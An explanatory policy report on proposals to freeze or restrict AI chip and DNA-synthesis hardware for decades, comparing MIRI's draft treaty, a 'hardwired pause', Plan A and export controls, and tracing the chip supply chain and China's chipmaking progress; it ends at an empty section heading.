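# Freezing the spread of AI and biological hardware for several decades: enforcement and feasibility

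## What would a decades-long freeze stop, and why aim at hardware?

A hardware freeze is a binding stop, meant to last for decades, on making, selling or spreading a class of machines. Current debate concerns the specialised chips used for advanced artificial intelligence, the factories that make those chips, and the laboratory equipment that synthesises DNA. The AI proposals come mostly from people who fear that companies will build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has published a full draft agreement to prevent this. The biological proposals respond to the fear that somebody will make a dangerous pathogen from synthetic DNA, and most of them stop well short of a freeze.

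### The machines

An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers by passing large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the weights, and further training can change an existing model. Inference is running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to figures in MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

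Arithmetic on that scale requires AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations that AI models need. Analysts measure a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running the trained model, called inference, can be done on a single cluster of only a few.

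Chip factories, known as fabs, print circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced chips depend on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for it.

DNA synthesis means making DNA of a chosen sequence without copying an existing strand. A synthesizer joins the four chemical letters of DNA in the order a computer file specifies. The established method is chemical, and newer instruments use enzymes. Many laboratories order DNA from a company, which can check the order and the customer for danger before making it (synthesis screening). A benchtop synthesizer is a small machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no outside company has to handle the order.

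### What "freeze" can mean

People use the word for at least four different policies, and an argument for one of them may be no argument for another.

Under a production halt, factories stop making AI chips or synthesizers, and those already sold keep working until they wear out. The world's stock stops growing, but whoever owns a large share of it keeps that share.

A ban on sales to new owners lets factories keep running but restricts the machines to the people or states that already have them. Export controls work this way against countries outside an agreement. Licensing is weaker, because new owners can still buy the equipment if they pass a check. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes that buyers of sensitive laboratory equipment in the United States should need approval before purchase and should register what they own.

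A limit on use allows the machines to exist and even multiply, but forbids running them beyond a set amount. MIRI's agreement is mainly of this type. It bans training above a compute threshold, requires monitoring of large groups of chips, and tracks new chips as they leave the factory without forbidding them. People could go on using today's models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, with the chips still in place, breakout time could be short, meaning the time a country that broke the agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability. If states also dismantled the existing chips and the supply chain, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

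A ban on better designs is a restriction on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions AI chip design as something an agreement might "potentially" cover, but leaves open where the boundary should lie. The reason to include it is that a cap on the number of chips would allow more computing power each time a better chip replaced an old one.

All four also need verification and enforcement, which writers often confuse. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Enforcement is what the parties do to prevent, stop or punish a violation. An inspector who finds a hidden data centre may not have the power to shut it down. Scher and colleagues design their monitoring to catch secret cheating and concede that it cannot prevent a state from cheating openly. They rely on export controls to counter open cheating, then sanctions, and as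 a last resort disrupting the project by other means.

### Why machines and not ideas

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gave an early and very general version of the argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could put it back, because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent."

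Bostrom's main illustration is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail there, because if a government closed its physics departments, thousands of idle physicists would wonder why, some would guess correctly, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. Confiscation would also fail, because glass and metal are everywhere. In the real world, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, which Bostrom considers lucky. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly thanks to treaties that could focus on controlling a scarce material.

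He therefore thinks restricting access to materials and instruments is a great way to reduce some threats but useless against others, because the economy needs the ingredients in too many places or they are already everywhere by the time someone has the dangerous idea. He gives DNA synthesis as a case where restriction could help, since a few closely monitored providers could offer it as a service instead of anybody being able to buy a machine. He thinks giving up technological progress in general is hopeless and would be a catastrophe if it succeeded, though he favours forgoing particular dangerous lines of work. He does not think equipment controls can protect against black balls in general. He thinks that would take pervasive surveillance and much stronger global government, and he declines to say whether the protection would justify them. He also leaves open whether a black ball exists.

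The case for an AI hardware freeze depends on whether AI chips are more like enriched uranium or more like glass. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons to think they are more like uranium. Large-scale training is detectable, because it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a government can keep them from someone far more easily than it can keep data, an algorithm or a trained model from them. Computing power is quantifiable, so parties can report an amount and check it. The supply chain also has chokepoints, which are steps with so few suppliers that a government could control all the later steps by controlling those few.

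AI models are harder to track than hardware. The weights of the leading openly published models come to about one terabyte, by Barnett's figure, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. He argues that a state might delete every copy of a dangerous model and still have no way of proving it to a rival. With chips, governments can be confident that no secret project is under way if they can account for nearly all of them and confirm that their use is harmless, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). How many chips can safely go unaccounted for depends on the number a secret project needs, which may be a small fraction of the world's stock.

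All of this describes the industry today. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries could eventually establish their own chip production, which would remove this means of control, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the concentration of chipmaking as a temporary opportunity. Barnett is less worried about manufacturing because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. He thinks it is considerably easier to track new chips from a few factories than to find those already sold.

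A hardware freeze would not stop researchers from finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so it would become less effective the longer it lasted. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year, which would compound to a factor of nearly 60,000 over ten years. That pace may not hold, especially with fewer chips to experiment on, but a freeze on hardware alone would still weaken over time. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well, a step it describes as controversial and normally a bad idea.

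### Decades or years

Despite that doubt, MIRI argues that a halt may need to last decades because alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match human interests, could take that long. A modern model's behaviour emerges from training, rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and is stored in billions of numbers whose meaning is mostly opaque. Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and they note that experts disagree widely about how hard it is. If it might take thirty years, an agreement designed to last three would be too short. Governments could end a long halt early if the work went well, for instance after several years of success in alignment research. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, dealing with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power would also take time. In its summary of the draft, the MIRI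 Technical Governance Team says cautiously of the halt's likely length that "this could mean decades".

The argument is about keeping an option open, so it depends on a long freeze being easier to cut short than a short one is to extend. Scher and colleagues also concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, though it might not be enough. If so, much of the benefit could come early, and the later decades would be insurance against alignment proving very hard.

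Others would accept a five-year pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario named Plan A, which Gan (2026) describes in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres in the meantime. A short pause might be enough because AI systems could by then do much of the alignment research themselves. OpenAI had a team with that goal, which it has since disbanded, and Anthropic has one now. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build, and that in either case people would have to get trustworthy work from a system whose own alignment is in question.

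Gan, an economist, has built a mathematical model of such pauses. In the model, each year of safety research at the ordinary pace cuts the danger of a system at any later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Five such years would cut it to below 1 per cent, so a pause of several decades would seem needlessly long. But Gan fitted that rate to a target the AI Futures Project had chosen by judgment, rather than measuring it, and he presents his numbers as an illustration. MIRI's central argument, put in the model's terms, is that nobody knows the rate.

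In the model, a pause also becomes harder to sustain over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in Gan's example, so a country that secretly resumes work needs less and less time to catch up, and deterring it costs more and more. Voluntary cooperation lasts 18.9 months in the example, or 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. Both figures are well short of Plan A's five years, and further still from several decades. Halting chip production would stop the growth in computing power, so advocates of a long pause have a reason to want a hardware freeze that advocates of a short one may not need.

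A third camp thinks the entire discussion is premature. A commentary from CEPA, a think tank in Washington, compares AI with missiles, whose export controls are based on specific figures for range and payload. It argues that nobody yet understands AI well enough to set lasting thresholds, and that blanket bans appeal to people because they avoid the work of specifying the risk. This criticism applies to any compute threshold, including MIRI's. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, but they treat this as a reason to set the limit low.

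### Where the biological debate joins

Making a biological weapon takes both knowledge and physical means. According to the Belfer Center report, AI will probably lower the knowledge barrier first, by helping people search the literature, work through protocols and find out why an experiment failed, which used to require years of experience. As this knowledge becomes easier to get, prevention depends more on controlling the physical steps. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes companies that synthesise DNA as one of the few chokepoints between digital know-how and biological capability.

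Leaders of the AI industry have adopted this reasoning. In a June 2026 open letter, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and dozens of others warned the US Congress of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers "will meaningfully erode" (quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic & Microsoft CEOs Call for Stricter Laws Against AI Biothreats*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). They asked for mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders, a much narrower measure than a freeze on the machines.

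How far AI lowers the barrier is uncertain. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that the effect cannot be measured with much rigour because biological data are too variable and hands-on laboratory skill matters too much. The Belfer Center report lists weaknesses in the physical barrier: insiders, suppliers that do not screen, and buyers who split a dangerous sequence across several orders. The argument from detectability is also much weaker for biological hardware than for AI chips, because a cluster for training a leading model fills a data centre, while a benchtop synthesizer fits on a table.

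No published treaty text appears to freeze both kinds of hardware. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would reserve certain AI chips and chipmaking capabilities for states that join, under international supervision. It addresses superintelligence and does not cover laboratory equipment. No comparably ambitious draft seems to exist for biology, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that the multilateral system had yet to take steps commensurate with the dangers of gene editing and synthetic biology. Anyone who wants to freeze both would have to write a biological agreement and combine it with an AI treaty that is still only a draft.

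## What have people proposed for AI?

Most published proposals would limit how people use AI chips but let factories keep making them. A few would stop production of chips that can train new models. MIRI's draft agreement, which limits use, is the most detailed proposal.

Early proposals called for shorter halts and included few means of enforcing them. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as described in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Later that year Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty built around a worldwide cap on the computing used to train a model. Newer proposals keep a cap and add rules about who may hold the chips.

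### A cap on training

MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement, from May 2026, goes through fifteen articles. The central articles limit the size of a training run. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities. From 10²² to 10²⁴, a developer must report the run beforehand, open its code and data to review, and get approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of a finished model above 10²³. Many older models used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and some of their developers have published the weights. Nobody can recall those weights, but governments can try to prevent large modifications to them.

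Developers had already exceeded these limits when the drafters chose them. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted compute, and training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about five times (roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). By MIRI's count, around 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Under the agreement, nobody could train any of these models again from scratch or build a successor. The drafters set the ceiling low to allow for better training methods, and they describe their numbers as guesses. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions, for example for medical systems or self-driving cars.

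The hardware rules are meant to make it possible to check compliance with the training limits. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. MIRI compares a group of that size to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Chips in separate buildings would count as one group if fast connections linked them or if they worked on the same task. The chips and data centres could remain privately owned. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

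The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the point at which a run requires approval, and about two years to perform 10²⁴, the point at which runs are banned outright. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the approval requirement much more easily than the ban. A two-year wait is a strong deterrent in an industry that replaces its models every few months, but a weaker one under an agreement meant to last for decades.

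Under the proposed agreement, any AI chip factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production. Member states could normally buy chips from one another, but buying chipmaking machines would need unanimous approval from the executive council. The machines would be controlled more strictly because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave, whereas chips are useful for only a few years. States outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor machines. The council could also limit annual chip production to replacements and modest growth, and a tight enough limit would come close to a hardware freeze. The drafters would rather let production continue because they value using the chips to run existing models. They treat a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback in case tracking fails.

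The executive council would at first, and perhaps permanently, consist of the United States and China. Other states could join the agreement without joining the council. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections under a separate arrangement, and the drafters suggest something similar here. The council would decide unanimously, so either country could block a change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold, but only for thirty days unless both countries agreed to extend the change. If training methods improved and either country opposed a stricter limit, the old limit would stay in force and allow increasingly capable models.

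The agreement has no expiry date. Members would review it every three years, and a state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice. According to MIRI, the other members could act during that year to ensure that the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and that state would have to cooperate. A government that was leaving because it wanted to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate. The agreement permits military action against violators as a last resort.

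MIRI suggests that governments agree to these measures in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking the chips on its own territory. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange information about their most capable systems and give notice of large training runs. Next, they would negotiate binding limits and jointly test the verification methods. Other countries would join once the two had a deal.

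A staged approach makes the first steps easier but the last one harder, because chips spread and models improve in the meantime. Barnett outlines a regime with much the same parts as MIRI's: a ban on training above a compute threshold, monitored data centres, tracked chip production and some restrictions on research. He presents it as an option governments should keep open in case they need it. People could keep running existing models, because he judges that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. If a developer built a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor inference, including on small clusters able to run that model. A training cap is much easier to accept if people can keep using AI freely, but they can do so only if governments impose the cap before anyone builds such a model.

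### Stopping the production of training chips

The simplest production halt would forbid the manufacture and sale of new AI accelerators for data centres. Governments would enforce it through export controls on EUV machines and agreements covering the chip factories. Supporters doubt that anyone can verify limits on software or on the use of chips, but a leading chip factory costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build and is very hard to hide. Supporters accept that weather forecasting, medical imaging and scientific computing would also lose their supply of new chips, and that the halt could cost trillions of dollars in total. It would have no set end, and governments could let supply grow back in steps once they thought it safe.

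A halt like this would leave existing chips in place. Developers could still train new models using today's data centres and better methods, although they could not keep multiplying the computing power used for each one. To stop training altogether, governments would also have to limit the use of existing chips, which would bring back the verification problem the halt was supposed to avoid.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper that addresses both parts, proposing what they call a hardwired pause. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explained the idea for general readers in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article that Mint carried in English. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make inference-only chips, which run approved models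 quickly but are designed to be impractical for training. Once there were enough of these, states would phase out the older chips. Some training chips could remain in "scientific preserves" under international control, for research that was declared and open to inspection.

The transition is delicate because the world will still run on chips that can train AI until the replacements arrive. Governments have to register these chips and check how they are used. During this period, the hardwired pause relies on a limit on use, much as MIRI's agreement does. It becomes a freeze on training hardware only after the old chips are phased out. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips.

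Fithian and his co-authors set a much looser standard for detecting cheating than MIRI does. Fithian told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, probably took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips, and he thinks it would be very hard to hide a training run that large behind other work. They accept that a small model trained on a single computer might escape detection. MIRI's agreement aims to monitor every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which means looking for clusters thousands of times smaller. The looser standard is enough if today's leading models are tolerable and only much larger training efforts are dangerous. Better training methods would make it less adequate, which is presumably why they make the length of the pause, "a decade or more", depend on how fast training becomes more efficient. In the interview, Holliday said "maybe 10 years".

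The pause would also help create a market for its own hardware. Some existing inference-only chips have one model's weights built permanently into the circuits, but few customers want a chip tied to a model that will soon be out of date. These chips would be a better purchase if new frontier models stopped arriving. The owners of the approved models would then face no new competitors, and Mint's version of the article warns that they could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them. MIRI's agreement would create a similar problem, because no newcomer could legally train a model to match the existing ones.

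The working paper examines only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing. Holliday thinks the United States could also pause alone for some time and that this might interest China. Fithian thinks a superpower determined to continue openly could be slowed down a lot, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than getting it to agree to one.

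Some campaigners want to go further and dismantle the chip factories and, in some versions of the proposal, the existing chips. That would lengthen breakout time, but it would also make hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 chips might give its owner little advantage if there were many millions of monitored chips elsewhere, but a large advantage if everyone else had scrapped theirs.

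### Development under joint supervision

The AI Futures Project published Plan A, the scenario with a five-year pause, in *AI 2040* in July 2026. It is called a plan because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor.

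Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* is the most readable account of the terms. It is by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario and speaks only for himself. Under the plan, the two governments tell chip designers and factories to ship only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors. Each government also traces its existing chips and moves them into data centres that the other can audit. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models there, up to a capability limit that both countries raise together until the pause begins. Other countries follow the rules as observers with little say, in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

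Plan A is close to the opposite of a hardware freeze. In the scenario, the government pays every American a dividend tied to the production of computing power, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Payments that large presuppose an enormous expansion in chipmaking. The ceiling on capability also differs from MIRI's cap on FLOP, because a developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned run in advance, whereas inspectors would have to test a model's abilities during and after training and might find out too late that it had passed the limit.

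The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. For every ten million chips a country owned, the other 1.5 per cent would be 150,000, more than the minimum Fithian gives for training GPT-6 Astra. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a secret project with the hidden chips would still need more than a decade to reach explosive growth in capability, and the pause in Plan A has to end before such a project could get there.

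*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a plan that relies mainly on restricting who may buy chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could meanwhile carry out the largest training runs in a joint project. The plan would slow the spread of hardware to new owners while allowing the most advanced development to continue.

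### What the United States could do alone

Some proposals need no treaty. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options for American regulation. In the first and easiest, the government would order a temporary stop to improvements in the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. It could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers, which would leave none for training. The paper presents the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

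The usual objection is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if its companies could not follow American ones closely, for instance by training on the output of American models. By this estimate, limits on American companies' computing would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. This supports a temporary slowdown, but gives little support to a unilateral freeze of several decades, because even a fourteen-month lead would be gone long before the freeze ended.

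Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres in the United States. By itself, the halt would not stop factories from making AI chips, and buyers could install them in existing buildings or in other countries.

### The main terms compared

| Proposal | What it bans | What stays legal | Who must join | How long it lasts | Does it freeze hardware? |
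|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; unmonitored groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Running existing models; small training runs; larger ones with approval; tracked chip production | United States and China first, then others | No end date; possibly decades | No, but its council could cap production |
| Simple production halt | Making and selling new accelerators for data centres | Using existing chips, including for training | The countries that control the chip supply chain | No end date | Yes |
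| Hardwired pause | Making chips that can train; later, keeping the old ones in use | Running approved models on inference-only chips; supervised research | United States and China | About ten years, perhaps more | Yes, for chips that can train |
| Plan A | Training above a shared ceiling; chips outside audited sites | Training below the ceiling; rapid growth in chip production | United States and China, with others as observers | Agreement in 2029, pause from 2035 to 2040 | No |
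| Secure Chips Agreement | Advanced chip imports by states without certified regulation | Production, and training in certified states | Chip-exporting states | A standing regime, like the NPT | No, it restricts who can buy |
| US-only pause | Improving the most capable models | Running models for customers | United States | A stopgap | No |

### Why few proposals aim for decades

Plan A rejects a much longer halt. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, so the parties should get what they want from this one within a decade or two. A secret project becomes more dangerous the longer it runs. Chips and training methods keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, two countries that do not trust each other can no longer verify a deal. A long delay would also postpone any help AI might give against other dangers, such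 as nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

Some of these reasons are weaker against a freeze on hardware than against Plan A. A booming chip industry gives a secret project more chips to divert. If production stopped everywhere, the project could not easily replace failed chips, although its training methods could still improve. A production freeze would also slow the spread of powerful chips to universities. Even so, Astral Codex Ten doubts that governments could stop technical progress completely without measures that look authoritarian or a general economic slowdown.

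All of these plans face the risk that agreements collapse, but the risk is greatest for MIRI's, which needs the US and China to keep agreeing for the longest. MIRI could reply that a deal that fails after fifteen years has still gained fifteen years, provided the parties are not better equipped to race at the end than they were at the start. A freeze on chipmaking would help with that, since no one would have accumulated new chips in the meantime.

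Plan A's supporters do not necessarily want superintelligence by 2040 either. In the scenario, governments hand control of dangerous powers such as nuclear weapons to AI systems once they are sure those systems are aligned. Astral Codex Ten considers delay much less dangerous after that point, and would accept waiting until 2100 if the systems said they needed that long to be certain that superintelligence was safe. The long wait would then depend on the AI systems being trustworthy, whereas under MIRI's agreement it would depend on governments.

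## Could the production of AI chips be stopped?

A few governments could stop most of the world's production of AI chips today, because nearly every leading chip depends on the same handful of companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that a complete halt is feasible for this reason. The main difficulty is China, which American export controls have pushed to build its own chip industry. That industry is well behind the leaders but already ships more than a million AI chips a year, and it would keep running if China did not join the halt. A halt of several decades would also have to continue after production is no longer concentrated in so few companies.

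### From design to data centre

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia leads the field, AMD competes with it, and Broadcom helps large companies such as Google design their own chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). These companies outsource manufacturing, mostly to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes almost all of the world's advanced processors.

TSMC coats a disc of silicon with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and projects the circuit pattern onto it one layer at a time. Japanese companies dominate the supply of photoresist and are among the main suppliers of the silicon, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a guide to the chokepoints by the campaign group PauseAI. The finest layers need ASML's EUV machines, each of which takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to transport, according to the Mint article. The mirrors inside come from the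 German company Zeiss, and probably nobody else could make them.

The finished processor can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. Manufacturers therefore place it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A separate step, called advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step with its CoWoS process, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale. Other companies then build the units into servers for data centres.

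| Step | Who controls it | Where | What else depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss | Germany | All EUV machines |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | Advanced processors for phones and computers; some memory |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung second | Taiwan, South Korea, some US plants | Advanced processors of every kind |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Ordinary memory competes for the same companies' capacity |
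| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Mostly AI accelerators and other high-end processors |

### Where to stop it, and how fast

Banning sales of EUV machines would be simple, because it takes only one government and one company. But factories would keep using the machines they have, so the ban would limit growth over several years without cutting current output. PauseAI points out that ASML's machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. Using them would stop production at once, but also cut off the supply of advanced processors for phones and computers.

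Taiwan could instead order TSMC to refuse designs for AI accelerators. Chips already in production would take some months to finish, and then the supply of new ones would end. The order would need to define AI accelerators precisely, because graphics processors for video games do much the same arithmetic.

HBM and advanced packaging look like better targets for a halt, since AI accelerators use so much of both. The think tank IFP points out that older and newer Nvidia chips compete for much of the same memory and packaging capacity, so limiting either would affect both generations. Halting HBM production might even help other memory buyers. Manufacturers have favoured AI customers because they pay more, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), and ordinary memory has become much more expensive.

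This would still miss some chips. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a processor from the American company Cerebras that is as large as a whole silicon wafer and holds 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself. It can train models without any HBM. A halt would have to stop such chips at the factory.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could not build a secret factory for leading AI chips at present, because such a plant is too large and complicated to hide. If better training methods made simpler chips dangerous, a smaller and cruder factory might be enough. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and expect hidden data centres to become a problem before hidden factories do.

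### What export controls have achieved

Export controls against China are the closest thing to a real test of these chokepoints. The United States put Huawei, China's leading chip designer, on a trade blacklist in 2019 and extended its restrictions to the whole Chinese chip industry in 2022 (Kwang and Lee, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). The controls are weaker than a freeze would be, because they apply to only some countries and Washington has changed them repeatedly.

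Changes in the past year show how unstable US export controls on AI chips are. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule had officials review each application instead of presuming they would refuse it. The rule capped shipments to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers and required testing in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By 11 May officials had approved 879,868 of the 3,444,160 chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), a German news summary. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the export-control bureau had pressed his staff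 to approve sales faster.

Then China held up the imports because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet allowed into the mainland. In November 2026 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, after selling $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the previous quarter.

A day earlier, the United States had restricted the rental of chips abroad. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for its American chips if it will give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That threshold is nearly fifty times the 16 H100s at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's agreement. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil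 also need a licence, because American officials consider those countries likely places for diversion. These rules changed direction twice within a year, and a thirty-year freeze would have to last through at least seven American presidential elections.

Some chips have also reached China illegally. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* mentions Nvidia processors arriving "unofficially" because Chinese developers depend on Nvidia's software. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury secretary, several agencies wanted to add Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, to a list of suspected smugglers. These are suspicions, and the size of the trade is hard to estimate, partly because smuggled chips leave few of the records that investigators normally follow.

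ByteDance and Alibaba sought more than 1.1 million accelerators for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but American officials refused. If smugglers delivered a tenth of that number to a secret project, it would have about as many chips as the minimum Fithian gives for training GPT-6 Astra. Controls can therefore block most of the trade and still let through enough chips for one large project.

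### China's own chips

Companies shipped about 4 million AI accelerators in China in 2025, according to figures Tom's Hardware takes from the Chinese site Guancha.cn. Nvidia sold 2.2 million of them. Subtracting Nvidia's and AMD's sales leaves roughly 1.6 million from Chinese companies, including 812,000 from Huawei. TrendForce, a market research company, expects shipments of advanced Chinese AI chips to grow by more than 83 per cent in 2026 and to take almost 90 per cent of the domestic market. That growth would bring Chinese companies' shipments to around 3 million, although the two sources' figures may not cover the same chips.

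The numbers overstate China's position, because its chips are weaker. Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia for training, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, but it will use them to run its models rather than train them. Huawei hopes to make up for its weaker chips by connecting as many as 100,000 in one cluster. It also plans new generations of chips up to 2029, each with about twice the computing power of the last.

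Memory is an immediate problem for these plans. Chinese companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent in two months of 2026 as HBM became scarce. The United States tightened controls on HBM in December 2024. According to CNews, a source told Reuters that Chinese buyers have since obtained Korean and American memory on the grey market. Huawei says it has its own versions of HBM but has not said who makes them. The Chinese memory company CXMT has tested an older generation of HBM and planned to begin producing it in 2026. If it succeeds, HBM could stop being a chokepoint well before EUV does.

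Lithography will take longer. China's factories use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print with 193-nanometre light instead of EUV's 13.5-nanometre light. A layer of water under the lens sharpens the image, but the finest patterns still take more steps, and each extra step can introduce errors. Kwang and Lee cite one analysis which found that the best processor made in China in late 2025 performed like the one in a leading phone from three years earlier.

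Until recently China had to import the better DUV machines, but in July 2026 it began producing its own (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML, and found that China's prototype EUV machine had yet to make a chip. A Huawei executive confirmed in October that work on EUV was under way but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Huawei is also looking for ways to do without EUV. It expects that by 2031 new circuit layouts will let it pack transistors as densely as a conventional 1.4-nanometre process would, which would be a remarkable achievement.

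Export controls have thus delayed China, but nobody knows how much of the remaining gap is due to them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that they constrained Chinese AI development without ending it. DeepSeek, for example, could use Nvidia chips it had bought before the rules took effect.

### How long the chokepoints might last

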